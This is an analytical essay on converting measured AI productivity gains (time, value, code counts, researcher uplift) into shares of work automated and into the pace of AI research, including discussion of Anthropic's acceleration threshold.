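Ali Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), the source of the 20% growth estimate discussed earlier, reports a newer experiment that paid participants more for better work. Merali randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 AI models or to none. They did professional tasks that took 26 minutes on average, such as revising a report or evaluating vendor contracts. Participants earned $15 for each task that expert graders scored at least 2 out of 7, and another $15 if it scored at least 5.

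Merali reports that AI raised grades by 18% and base earnings per minute by 81%. Earnings including the bonus rose by 146%, with speed and quality contributing almost equally. Both earnings increases are larger than the group averages support. Merali gets the 81% by dividing the $0.56 gain in base earnings per minute by $0.69, the constant from a regression that controls for profession and task. Such a constant normally describes one reference group rather than everyone who worked without AI. The control group averaged $0.98 a minute, and people with AI averaged 50% more, or 71% more when the bonus is included.

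Average time fell by much less. The control group took 1,600 seconds per task and people with AI took 101 seconds less, a 6% cut that isn't statistically significant. Average earnings per minute can rise much more than average time falls, because a few very fast workers raise average earnings per minute a lot. Suppose two people each spend 30 minutes on a $15 task, and with AI one takes 10 minutes and the other takes 46. Their average time falls by 7%, but their average earnings per minute rise by 83%.

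| Measure | Uplift | 1 − 1/U |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1.07x | 6% |
| Base earnings per minute, from group averages | 1.50x | 33% |
| Base earnings per minute, as published | 1.81x | 45% |
| Total earnings per minute, from group averages | 1.71x | 42% |
| Total earnings per minute, as published | 2.46x | 59% |

Only the first row measures the share of human time that AI removed. Merali's growth estimate leaves out the bonus, so the quality gain doesn't inflate it, but the estimate does start from the 81%. Starting from 1.07x instead and keeping Merali's other assumptions would lower the estimate from 20% to 7%.

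The last two rows also depend on the size of the bonus, which Merali chose. If the bonus had been $5 and everyone had worked the same way, total earnings per minute would have risen by 59% instead of 71%. With a $45 bonus, they would have risen by 91%.

Merali also compared older and newer models. Tasks took 8% less time with each additional year of model progress, but people's grades didn't improve in the same way. On analytical and writing tasks, answers from the models alone gained about half a grade point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged above 6. People using the models averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, compared with 3.5 for people working without AI. The estimate of how grades changed with compute for people using AI is imprecise, but its 95% interval, about −0.3 to +0.3 points per tenfold increase, excludes the half-point gain for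 the models alone.

Merali concludes that people made the strongest models' work worse. If this is also true outside the experiment, employers could sometimes get better work by removing the human step, and the quality of AI-assisted work would be a poor guide to how much AI could take over. But the evidence comes from short, self-contained tasks, and an employer would also need to know how often the AI's unedited work contained serious errors.

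### Savings that come from worse work

People can also finish sooner by doing worse work. Suppose an analyst who usually takes eight hours to write a report takes four with AI, but the new report is less thorough. If the analyst could have written an equally thin report in five hours without AI, then AI saved only one hour in five, or 20%. A trial that recorded only the times would show a 50% saving, because it would also count the three hours saved by lowering the standard.

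Several experiments have found lower quality with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to produce a correct solution. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compared several ways of writing stories with AI. In one, called "Human Confirmation", ratings of how interesting the stories were fell from 4.96 without AI to 4.72 with it. The other methods, in which people took a more active part in ideas and outlines, showed no such decline. Neither result shows how large such losses typically are, because the first concerns a task that GPT-4 couldn't do and the second a small change in one kind of writing.

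Lower quality can also use up the saved time later. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) describes research by He and colleagues on programmers using Cursor's AI agent, who finished tasks sooner but wrote worse code that slowed their later work. A trial that ends before the slowdown measures only the initial time saving.

Most measured speedups for programmers can't rule this out. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) collected 14 studies of AI's effect on programmers' productivity. Nine measured completion time, four counted commits (saved sets of code changes) and one counted lines of code. In METR's second developer trial, some participants said their code quality, or the amount of documentation and tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. The measured savings could therefore be too high or too low, depending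 on whether the work was better with or without AI.

Researchers could reduce the problem by having reviewers send back any work below the usual standard, without telling them which work involved AI, and adding the repair time to the total. This would still miss defects that appear only months later.

### Asking about value instead of speed

Surveys can capture quality by asking people about the value of their work, as METR did when it surveyed technical workers between February and April 2026. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR recruited them mainly through GitHub, academic directories, its own networks and X, and paid about 70% of them.

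Besides the questions about months of work and copies of the respondent, METR asked what fraction of the value people would have produced without AI. It defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Only this question was also asked about other years. The median respondent put the value uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

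A question about speed can miss quality gains completely. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* asked how long a one-day task takes with AI. An engineer who used AI to produce much better code in a full day would answer one day, which is an uplift of 1x.

But a question about value doesn't isolate quality either. Someone whose work is now worth twice as much might write the same reports twice as fast, write better reports in the same time, or do different work. To separate these cases, researchers could also ask workers how long last month's work would have taken with AI if it had only needed to be as good as before.

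Asking users about their output doesn't solve the problem. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, AI users estimated their output relative to a pre-AI baseline of 100. Their answers had almost no correlation (0.008) with the time they said AI had saved them, and 36% reported producing less than before. Users may have spent the saved time on quality or leisure, or they may have misjudged either their output or the time saved.

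People may also misjudge the value of their own work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, which METR tentatively attributes to their knowing about its earlier finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, which suggests they find it valuable. However, METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the value of better work. It recommends that AI companies ask about employees' gains from managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased.

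### Whether to count quality

Forecasters who want to know how much human work AI has automated have a good reason to count time alone, because a quality gain by itself frees nobody to do anything else. If they have only a value uplift, U, they need to take the quality gain out before converting it. Let q be the value of an average piece of work with AI divided by its value without AI. If the mix of tasks stays the same,

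U = q/(1 − time saving)

time saving = 1 − q/U

A value uplift of 2x means a time saving of 50% if quality hasn't changed, 37.5% if each piece of work is worth 25% more, and zero if each piece is worth twice as much.

Counting only the hours people work can also mislead, because people may spend the time AI saves on improving their work. If AI cuts the time the analyst needs for an ordinary report from eight hours to six, but the analyst spends the other two making the report better, the recorded saving is zero, even though an ordinary report now takes 25% less time. The best way to measure automation is to compare the time needed to reach the old standard with and without AI. This also avoids counting time saved by lowering quality.

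Forecasts of research output need to account for quality. Suppose a researcher runs ten experiments a month and two produce useful results. If AI helps choose the experiments and three of the ten produce useful results, useful results rise by 50% with no change in hours worked. For this reason, METR recommends that companies tracking AI's effect on their research ask about value instead of speed, though it acknowledges that value is only a proxy for faster progress.

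The two kinds of forecaster disagree only if they need one number for both purposes. A model of AI research can use the time saving to estimate the share automated and use q separately to raise the value of each result. If a forecaster instead put the researcher's 1.5x into 1 − 1/U, METR's simplified timelines model would treat a third of the research as automated and give the remaining tasks 1.5 times as much labour, even though AI hadn't saved the researcher any time.

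## Converting counts of code and other output

A company that measures neither time nor value may still count lines of code, pull requests or releases. A count isn't a speedup, because it also depends on how long people spend producing that kind of output:

M = g × (hours on the task with AI / hours on it before AI)

Here M is the factor by which the count rises and g is the speedup on the task. Suppose AI doubles the engineer's coding speed, so g is 2. If the engineer still codes for four hours a day, pull requests rise from four to eight and M is 2. If the engineer codes for six hours, M is 3. If the engineer codes for two hours and spends the rest of the day on documents, M is 1. In every case, the original four hours of coding now take two, which saves 25% of the engineer's old eight-hour day, but 1 − 1/M gives 50%, 67% and 0%.

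### From lines of code to releases

The result also depends on which output someone counts. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools, and compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a finished pull request.

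The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who was similarly active on the same date a year earlier. It used the earlier year because many people who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A repository holds one project's code, and a release is a version that developers publish for others to use.

| What someone counts | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three | 1 − 1/U |
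|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x | 94% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9x | 74% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x | 64% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x | 60% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x | 33% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | 1.3x | 23% |

A forecaster who treated each count as an uplift could conclude that AI had automated 94%, 64% or 23% of the same developers' work. None of these is a measured share of hours, because GitHub doesn't record how long people work. A developer who started spending evenings with a coding agent would raise several of the counts without saving any time.

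The combined factors also give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined number of commits rises by only 11%. The gains on GitHub were largest among the least active developers. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active. Weighting each quarter by its usual number of commits lowers the combined factor from 2.8x to about 2.0x, and the share from 64% to 51%.

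Another problem is that Demirer and colleagues add up percentages from different people. The autocomplete estimates come from 2022 and the agent estimates from 2025, by which time many developers probably already used autocomplete. Multiplying the gain from autocomplete by the gain from agents would give 49x instead of 17.3x for lines of code, but still 1.3x for releases.

People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To test this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software to run on different machines, raised commits by 23%. Even if the whole Docker effect came from busy projects, most of the 109% gain from interactive agents would remain.

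The estimate for releases is less certain. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, about one in six of those who adopted Claude Code. Releases rose by 29% for Claude Code users but hardly at all for users of the other two tools with separate estimates. The 1.3x also leaves out any help from autonomous agents, which can't publish releases. It doesn't measure the size of a release either, so putting twice as many features into each one doesn't count as a gain.

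### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which software passes through six stages, from lines of code to releases. Each stage after the first combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as checking the code or deciding what to include. If output at one stage rises by a factor G and effort at the next stage doesn't change, output there rises by

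[θ·G^ρ + 1 − θ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is the CES function again. Here σ measures how well extra output from the previous stage makes up for limited effort at the next, and θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the previous stage.

They estimated both parameters from autocomplete, because it helps only with writing lines. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. With these values, the 3.28x increase in lines becomes

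[0.75 × 3.28^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3) = 1.54x

for files, close to the 1.51x in the data. Applying the formula four more times gives 1.09x for releases, compared with 1.10x in the data.

If AI could write unlimited code instantly, the model would still predict only a 1.09x increase in releases, because people would have to do everything else at the same pace. The short formula would convert this into an automated share of 9%, even though AI wrote all the code. A count at the end of a production chain can therefore greatly understate how much work AI does at the beginning.

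Given interactive agents' effect on lines of code, the model predicts that they would raise commits by about 1.3x if they only wrote code. Commits actually rose by 2.1x, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help at later stages. If so, the gap between the gains in lines and in releases should narrow as agents take over more of those stages.

The elasticity of 0.25 is only suggestive, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. It depends heavily on the drop between lines and files, which in turn depends on whether a line of code still does as much as before. If autocomplete doubles the length of code that does the same job, the real increase in code is 1.64x instead of 3.28x, and σ = 1 fits the later stages better than σ = 0.25. Demirer and colleagues argue that wordiness isn't a concern for autocomplete because developers accept or reject every suggestion, but a developer in a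 hurry could still accept a wordy one.

The model also holds effort at later stages fixed. If developers used some of the time they saved on typing for review, that extra effort produced part of the gain at later stages, and the true σ is lower than 0.25.

App stores provide counts from an even later stage, when software is released and used. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have more time to discover and use apps. If users' time is the limit, total use would stay the same even if developers wrote ten times as many good apps, so total use isn't a suitable input for estimating how much of developers'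 work AI has automated.

### Pull requests at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports a 2.09-fold rise in pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling them. Among the 802 developers studied, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The short formula converts this rise into a share of 52%.

The study's main estimate of AI's effect is much smaller, at 1.46x, or a share of 32%. It compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI and removes changes that affected the whole company in the same month. AI may have caused some of those changes, since almost everyone's use of it grew steeply in early 2026, so the estimate could be too low. It could also be too high, because productive developers may use AI more.

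Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Counting pull requests per author leaves out the time other people spend reviewing them. Suppose a pull request used to take 3 hours to write and 1 hour to review. If AI halves the writing time, authors write twice as many per hour, but the total time per pull request falls only from 4 hours to 2.5, an uplift of 1.6x. If the company then stops reviewing a third of them, the average falls to about 2.2 hours and the uplift rises to 1.85x.

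The share of this company's pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Over the same period, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. If automated review is as good as human review, the company has automated part of its reviewers' work; otherwise, some of the saving comes from a lower standard. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but defects that appear later could still be more common.

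### From eight times the code to an uplift

Kwa instead uses a count as one input to a model of how researchers divide their time. He starts from Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in merged code per engineer. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, which is roughly the median answer he got from people he asked. He also assumes that AI doesn't speed up their other work and that a line of code is worth as much as before. If σ between coding and other work is 1, researchers keep dividing their time in the same way, and their uplift is

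U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83x

where β is the share of time they spent coding before AI. For other values of σ, Kwa combines the CES uplift formula with the relation

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

and solves for the coding speedup, g. The last column of the table adds the share of old working hours that AI would save, which is half of 1 − 1/g because coding took half the time.

| σ | Coding speedup (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) | Old hours saved |
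|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x | 50% |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x | 48% |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x | 44% |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x | 40% |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x | 38% |

The uplift barely changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel, as METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* illustrates with an interactive chart. When σ is low, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code, but the extra code adds little value. When σ is high, the extra code is worth more, but part of the eightfold rise comes from researchers spending more hours on coding, so AI has sped it up less.

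Near σ = 1, changing σ changes the logarithm of the uplift by approximately

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The bracket is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. At M = 8 it is 0.08, so the uplift stays within 3% of 2.83x for any σ between 0.5 and 2. For other counts, the uplift varies more with σ. The table uses Kwa's formulas with the same 50% coding share.

| Rise in code output (M) | Uplift at σ = 0.5 | Uplift at σ = 1 | Uplift at σ = 2 |
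|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.53x | 1.41x | 1.31x |
| 8x | 2.75x | 2.83x | 2.91x |
| 20x | 3.36x | 4.47x | 5.96x |

Even at M = 8, the result depends strongly on β, which nobody has measured. The uplift at σ = 1 is 1.9x if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding and 4.3x if they spent 70%. Kwa says he is very uncertain about β and that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

Under Kwa's assumptions with σ = 1, AI saves 44% of the old hours, and the rest of the gain comes from researchers writing much more code than they used to. Applying 1 − 1/U directly would overstate the automated share, giving 88% for the eightfold count and 65% for the 2.83x uplift.

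### A lower limit on substitution

The same count is evidence against very low values of σ. At σ = 0, code is useful only in a fixed proportion to other work. If coding used to take half the time and now takes none, researchers can do twice as much of everything else, so they have a use for only twice as much code, which rules out an eightfold rise.

At σ = 0.3, an eightfold rise is possible, but only if AI makes coding 114 times as fast and researchers now spend 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible. He thinks the speedup is below 23x and researchers still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which would mean σ is at least 0.5.

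This limit depends on the coding share too. If researchers had spent 87.5% of their time coding before AI, an eightfold rise would be possible even at σ = 0. The limit also assumes that the additional code is useful, as a commenter on Kwa's note pointed out. If three quarters of the new code served no purpose, the useful amount would only have doubled, and the count would no longer rule out σ = 0.

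### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up a throwaway plotting script more than it speeds up code that controls an expensive training run. Another version of Kwa's model therefore separates low-stakes from high-stakes code. He sets σ between them to 0.5 because more plotting scripts can't easily make up for less training code. He also assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. He sets σ between coding as a whole and other work to 1.

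Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. To reach eight times the total output, AI has to make low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast to produce and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. Researchers then spend 26% of their coding time on low-stakes code, but produce 11.8 times as much of it and 4.2 times as much high-stakes code. The high-stakes code limits what the rest is worth, so the value of all their code rises 6.2-fold instead of eightfold. Taking the square root of 6.2 gives an uplift of 2.49x.

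| Share of old coding time on low-stakes code | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4x | 2.1x | 2.33x |
| 70% | 13.8x | 2.4x | 2.39x |
| 50% | 22.6x | 2.8x | 2.49x |
| 30% | 44.9x | 3.6x | 2.66x |

Kwa considers shares outside this range implausible. The uplift is lower than in the simple version but remains above 2x. It is also more sensitive to σ, changing by up to 17% in either direction when low-stakes code took 30% of coding time.

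### Wordy code and barely useful code

Kwa's own best estimate is about 2.5x, and he gives three plausible reasons why the true figure could be below 2x.

AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who completed jobs both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it (a 95% interval). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a central estimate of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, reduces it to 4.4-fold. The version with two kinds of code then gives an uplift between 1.84x and 2.08x.

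Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about half of the eightfold rise. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and it reached 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. Newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones before, so most of the later growth should be real. But this argument covers only the growth from 2.5 to 8, a factor of 3.2. If all the earlier growth were padding, the simple formula would give an uplift of 1.8x. Researchers who no longer have time to read their code may also let it grow longer.

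Some code is a Cadillac task because it does something new that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include making a visual map of how a project's tasks depend on each other and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. He argues that such code must be worth something if people choose to spend time on it. If AI makes a task 25 times as fast and someone still spends an hour on it, the result should be worth at least an hour of their usual work, or 4% of the normal value of 25 hours of coding by hand.

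Kwa suggests that barely useful code might be worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. At those values, barely useful code would have to make up 53% to 63% of everything Anthropic merges to bring the simple estimate below 2x on its own. This calculation probably discounts the code too much, because the CES function already assumes that each additional piece of code is worth less than the one before.

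Researchers may also write code because it has become more fun. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast, and researchers raise its share of their time from 50% to 80% because they enjoy it. They produce eight times as much code but only 40% as much of everything else. At σ = 1, their uplift is

(8 × 0.4)^0.5 = 1.8x

If they had kept spending half their time coding, they would have produced only five times as much code, but their uplift would have been 2.2x. Records of how they spend their time wouldn't reveal the problem, because an analyst who saw eight times the code and an 80% coding share would infer that σ was nearly 2 and estimate an uplift of 2.9x.

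Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trials, agrees that a 2x uplift for a single researcher is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one measure. Rush suggests that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x. He also worries more than Kwa does about who counts as a contributor. Anthropic includes anyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so the average could change when different people start or stop coding.

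The table applies Kwa's simple formula, with σ = 1, to three estimates of the increase in useful code.

| Assumption | Increase in useful code | Uplift | 1 − 1/U | Old hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8x | 2.83x | 65% | 44% |
| Code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4x | 2.09x | 52% | 39% |
| Rush's example | 2.5x | 1.58x | 37% | 30% |

The disagreement matters more for the uplift than for the share of old hours. Coding took only half of those hours, so even infinitely fast coding couldn't save more than 50% of them.

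The true uplift could also be higher than Kwa's estimate, because he assumes AI speeds up only coding. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, his estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.2x. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

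### Reconciling the two elasticities

Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25, while Kwa argues that σ must be at least 0.5. Both can be right because they describe substitution between different kinds of work. The 0.25 applies between code and the later effort of turning it into finished software, where no amount of extra code makes up for failing to test any of it. Kwa's σ applies between coding and the rest of a researcher's day, which can replace each other more easily. For example, a researcher who can't decide between two designs by thinking can have AI write code to try both. Kwa also seems to count code review as part of coding, so his coding category combines several stages that Demirer and colleagues separate.

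Using 0.25 in Kwa's model shows how different the two quantities are. An eightfold rise in code would then require AI to make coding about 270 times as fast, and researchers would spend only 1.5% of their time coding.

The two models also treat time differently. Kwa lets researchers move freely between coding and other work, while Demirer and colleagues hold effort at later stages fixed. Suppose two kinds of work have equal weight, the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.25, and one of them becomes instant. Output rises to at most 1.26 times its original level if nobody can switch to the other kind, and to 2.52 times if everyone can. A low elasticity therefore limits a single researcher who can switch tasks within the hour much less than it limits a company whose reviewers are already busy.

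These differences explain how both elasticities could be right, but they don't show that eight times as much merged code is eight times as much useful coding output. Interactive agents on GitHub increased lines of code by 8.4x, close to Anthropic's figure, but commits by 2.1x and releases by 1.2x. If Anthropic's commits had also risen by 2.1x, and commits were the better measure of what coding produces, Kwa's formula would give an uplift of 1.4x instead of 2.83x. The same calculation with releases would give 1.1x.

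Releases are probably too strict a measure for research, because a script that settles a question about a model is useful even if nobody publishes it. The GitHub figures also average individual developers' percentage changes, including those of many occasional contributors, whereas Anthropic's figure is a ratio of total code per person. A count of completed experiments at Anthropic would be more informative than either. Kwa's estimate would be much more credible if completed experiments had risen nearly as much as lines of code. If they had only doubled, most of the additional code probably contributed little to research.

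## From a researcher's speedup to the pace of research

Forecasters of AI timelines want to know how much AI speeds up AI progress, and neither coding speed nor a researcher's output measures that. A researcher who codes eight times as fast may get less than three times as much research done, because coding is only part of the job. Their company's models may then improve less than twice as fast, because testing ideas also takes computing power, which doesn't increase when researchers work faster. People often quote one of these speedups as if it were another, but putting each into 1 − 1/U gives a different share of work automated.

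### Serial and parallel uplift

A researcher's uplift can mean two things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines both by comparison with Anthropic without AI. *Serial uplift* is how many times as fast Anthropic's staff would then have to work to get as much done as they do now. *Parallel uplift* is how many times as many staff it would need, with the same mix of skills.

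Making researchers faster helps more than adding researchers. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, a researcher who works twice as fast can plan and analyse the whole series in half the time. A second researcher would mostly wait for the first, and the two would also spend time keeping each other informed.

In the AI Futures Model, a model of AI timelines, serial uplift is the square root of parallel uplift. AI that helps as much as quadrupling the staff therefore helps as much as having the same staff work twice as fast. One manager could report this uplift as 4x and another as 2x, and the formula 1 − 1/U would then give the share of work automated as 75% or 50%.

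The parallel figure belongs in the formula, because the formula counts amounts of labour. If AI takes over three quarters of the tasks, people can spend four times as many hours on each remaining task, as if the company had four times the staff. The serial figure already includes a discount for dividing work among more people. A forecaster who has only a serial uplift, U, should square it first:

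f = 1 − 1/U²

The square root is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If serial uplift were parallel uplift to the power 0.3 instead of 0.5, a serial uplift of 2x would be equivalent to having ten times the staff, and the share of work automated would be 90%. Trials that time people on fixed tasks don't need this conversion, because they measure hours directly.

### Adding computing power

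Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests a rough rule for how labour and computing power combine, which Kwa uses to interpret his own estimates:

pace of research = (serial uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both the speed of the staff and the computing power for experiments doubles the pace. If computing power stays the same, doubling the pace takes a serial uplift of

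2^(1/0.55) = 3.5x

Kwa's estimate of 2.83x for Anthropic's researchers gives a pace of only 1.77x.

The table shows the shares of work automated that correspond to the researcher uplift behind a doubling in the pace of research. It compares them with the share a forecaster might get by putting 2x directly into 1 − 1/U.

| Figure that someone inverts | Factor | 1 − 1/U |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of research | 2x | 50% |
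| Serial uplift | 3.5x | 72% |
| Parallel uplift, using the square root | 12.4x | 92% |

Inverting the pace directly gives a share that is far too low, because it counts the slow growth caused by limited computing power as work that people still do. The 92% also depends on assuming that σ is 0, while Kwa uses 1. In his model, if coding took half of researchers' time before AI, it must become 12.4 times as fast to produce a 3.5x uplift. That would save 92% of the old coding hours but only 46% of all working hours.

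Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement rather than measuring them. Redwood Research also considers a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the pace takes a serial uplift of 2.7x with an exponent of 0.7 and 10x with 0.3. The rule is meant only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. Beyond that, a shortage of computing power could limit progress much more than the rule predicts.

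The rule covers only research that improves algorithms. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, and faster researchers don't speed that up. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so

overall pace = 2/3 × (serial uplift)^0.55 + 1/3

Doubling overall progress then takes a serial uplift of 5.3x instead of 3.5x. Kwa's 2.83x would speed up overall progress by only about 1.5x.

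### Anthropic's twofold threshold

These distinctions matter for a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace (roughly, two years of progress in one). Anthropic counts only acceleration that comes from AI, so speedups from a larger staff or more computing power can't trigger the threshold.

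In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It also reported a survey in which technical staff put their productivity uplift from the model at about 4x, compared with using no AI. Anthropic estimated that this uplift made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times as large.

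The two results are compatible under Greenblatt's rule, since a serial uplift of 4x speeds up overall progress by about 1.75x. But the rule doesn't support Anthropic's claim that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly 40x. Redwood Research expects a doubling at about 5x and believes the AI Futures Model would give about 8x. Redwood adds that Anthropic may be relying on an internal model less conservative than the public ones, and that the company should publish any such model or let outsiders review it.

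Anthropic's numbers fit the rule much better if staff meant parallel uplift.

| What 4x means | Serial uplift | Overall progress | Uplift needed for a doubling, in the same unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same staff working four times as fast | 4x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| Four times as many staff | 2x | 1.3x | 28x |

On the second reading, a doubling needs seven times the reported uplift, which is close to Anthropic's "order of magnitude". This doesn't show that staff read the question that way, and they might have had new-task uplift in mind. Redwood Research complains that Anthropic published neither the question nor how long people spent answering it. At the time, Redwood Research guessed with low confidence that serial uplift was about 1.55x, which would speed up overall progress by 1.2x.

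The difference between the two readings matters even more for the later poll, in which staff rated themselves 12 times as productive. If 12x is a serial uplift, the rule gives overall progress of 2.9x, well past the threshold. If it is a parallel uplift, the rule gives 1.65x.

Anthropic based its decision mainly on daily use of the model, rather than on the survey. In that use, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Of 18 staff Anthropic asked, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding tools. Early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own also turned out to be exaggerated. In some of those cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

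The strongest evidence in the other direction was a jump in capability. Anthropic tracks its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. With Mythos Preview, the score began rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and concluded that the gains came from human research, with little help from AI. It acknowledges that it can't publish the details, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

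Anthropic also argued that the jump could reflect only help from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research replied that if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause a larger one. This is a good objection, but it doesn't affect Anthropic's claim that people made the advances.

Anthropic's later system cards reached similar conclusions with less detail. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers and engineers and did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In September, it described Claude Fable 5.1's ability to accelerate its research as "in line with current trends" and reported that METR's testing was consistent with this assessment. Neither statement includes a speedup figure, so they neither confirm nor rule out a high uplift for individual staff. According to METR's *Updated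 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave METR some unpublished results of its internal monitoring for signs of accelerating research.

Total progress can also double without crossing the threshold. METR's November finding that development at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier includes the effect of more computing power. Kwa estimates that computing power triples every year. Under Greenblatt's rule, that alone would speed up research by about 1.6x if new ideas didn't become harder to find. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, research would be 5.1 times as fast, but AI's contribution would have only just reached 2x.

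### When acceleration sustains itself

AI could double the pace of research once and then not increase it any further, so forecasters also want to know whether each improvement in AI leads to another at least as large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing.

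In their model, better AI increases research effort, which improves algorithms, which in turn improve AI. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the strengths of these three steps exceeds 1.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency gained per 1% of extra research effort | 1% |
| Index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% | 0.065 |
| Research effort gained per index point | must exceed about 15% |

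The first value comes from growth rates. Algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year, and research inputs have also roughly tripled, so each 1% of extra effort has gone with about 1% more efficiency. The second comes from the relationship between a model's score on Epoch's index and the computing power used to train it. It implies about 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency. The third value is then

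1/(1 × 6.5) = 0.15

Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the last and increases research effort by 15%. The extra effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds about one more point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

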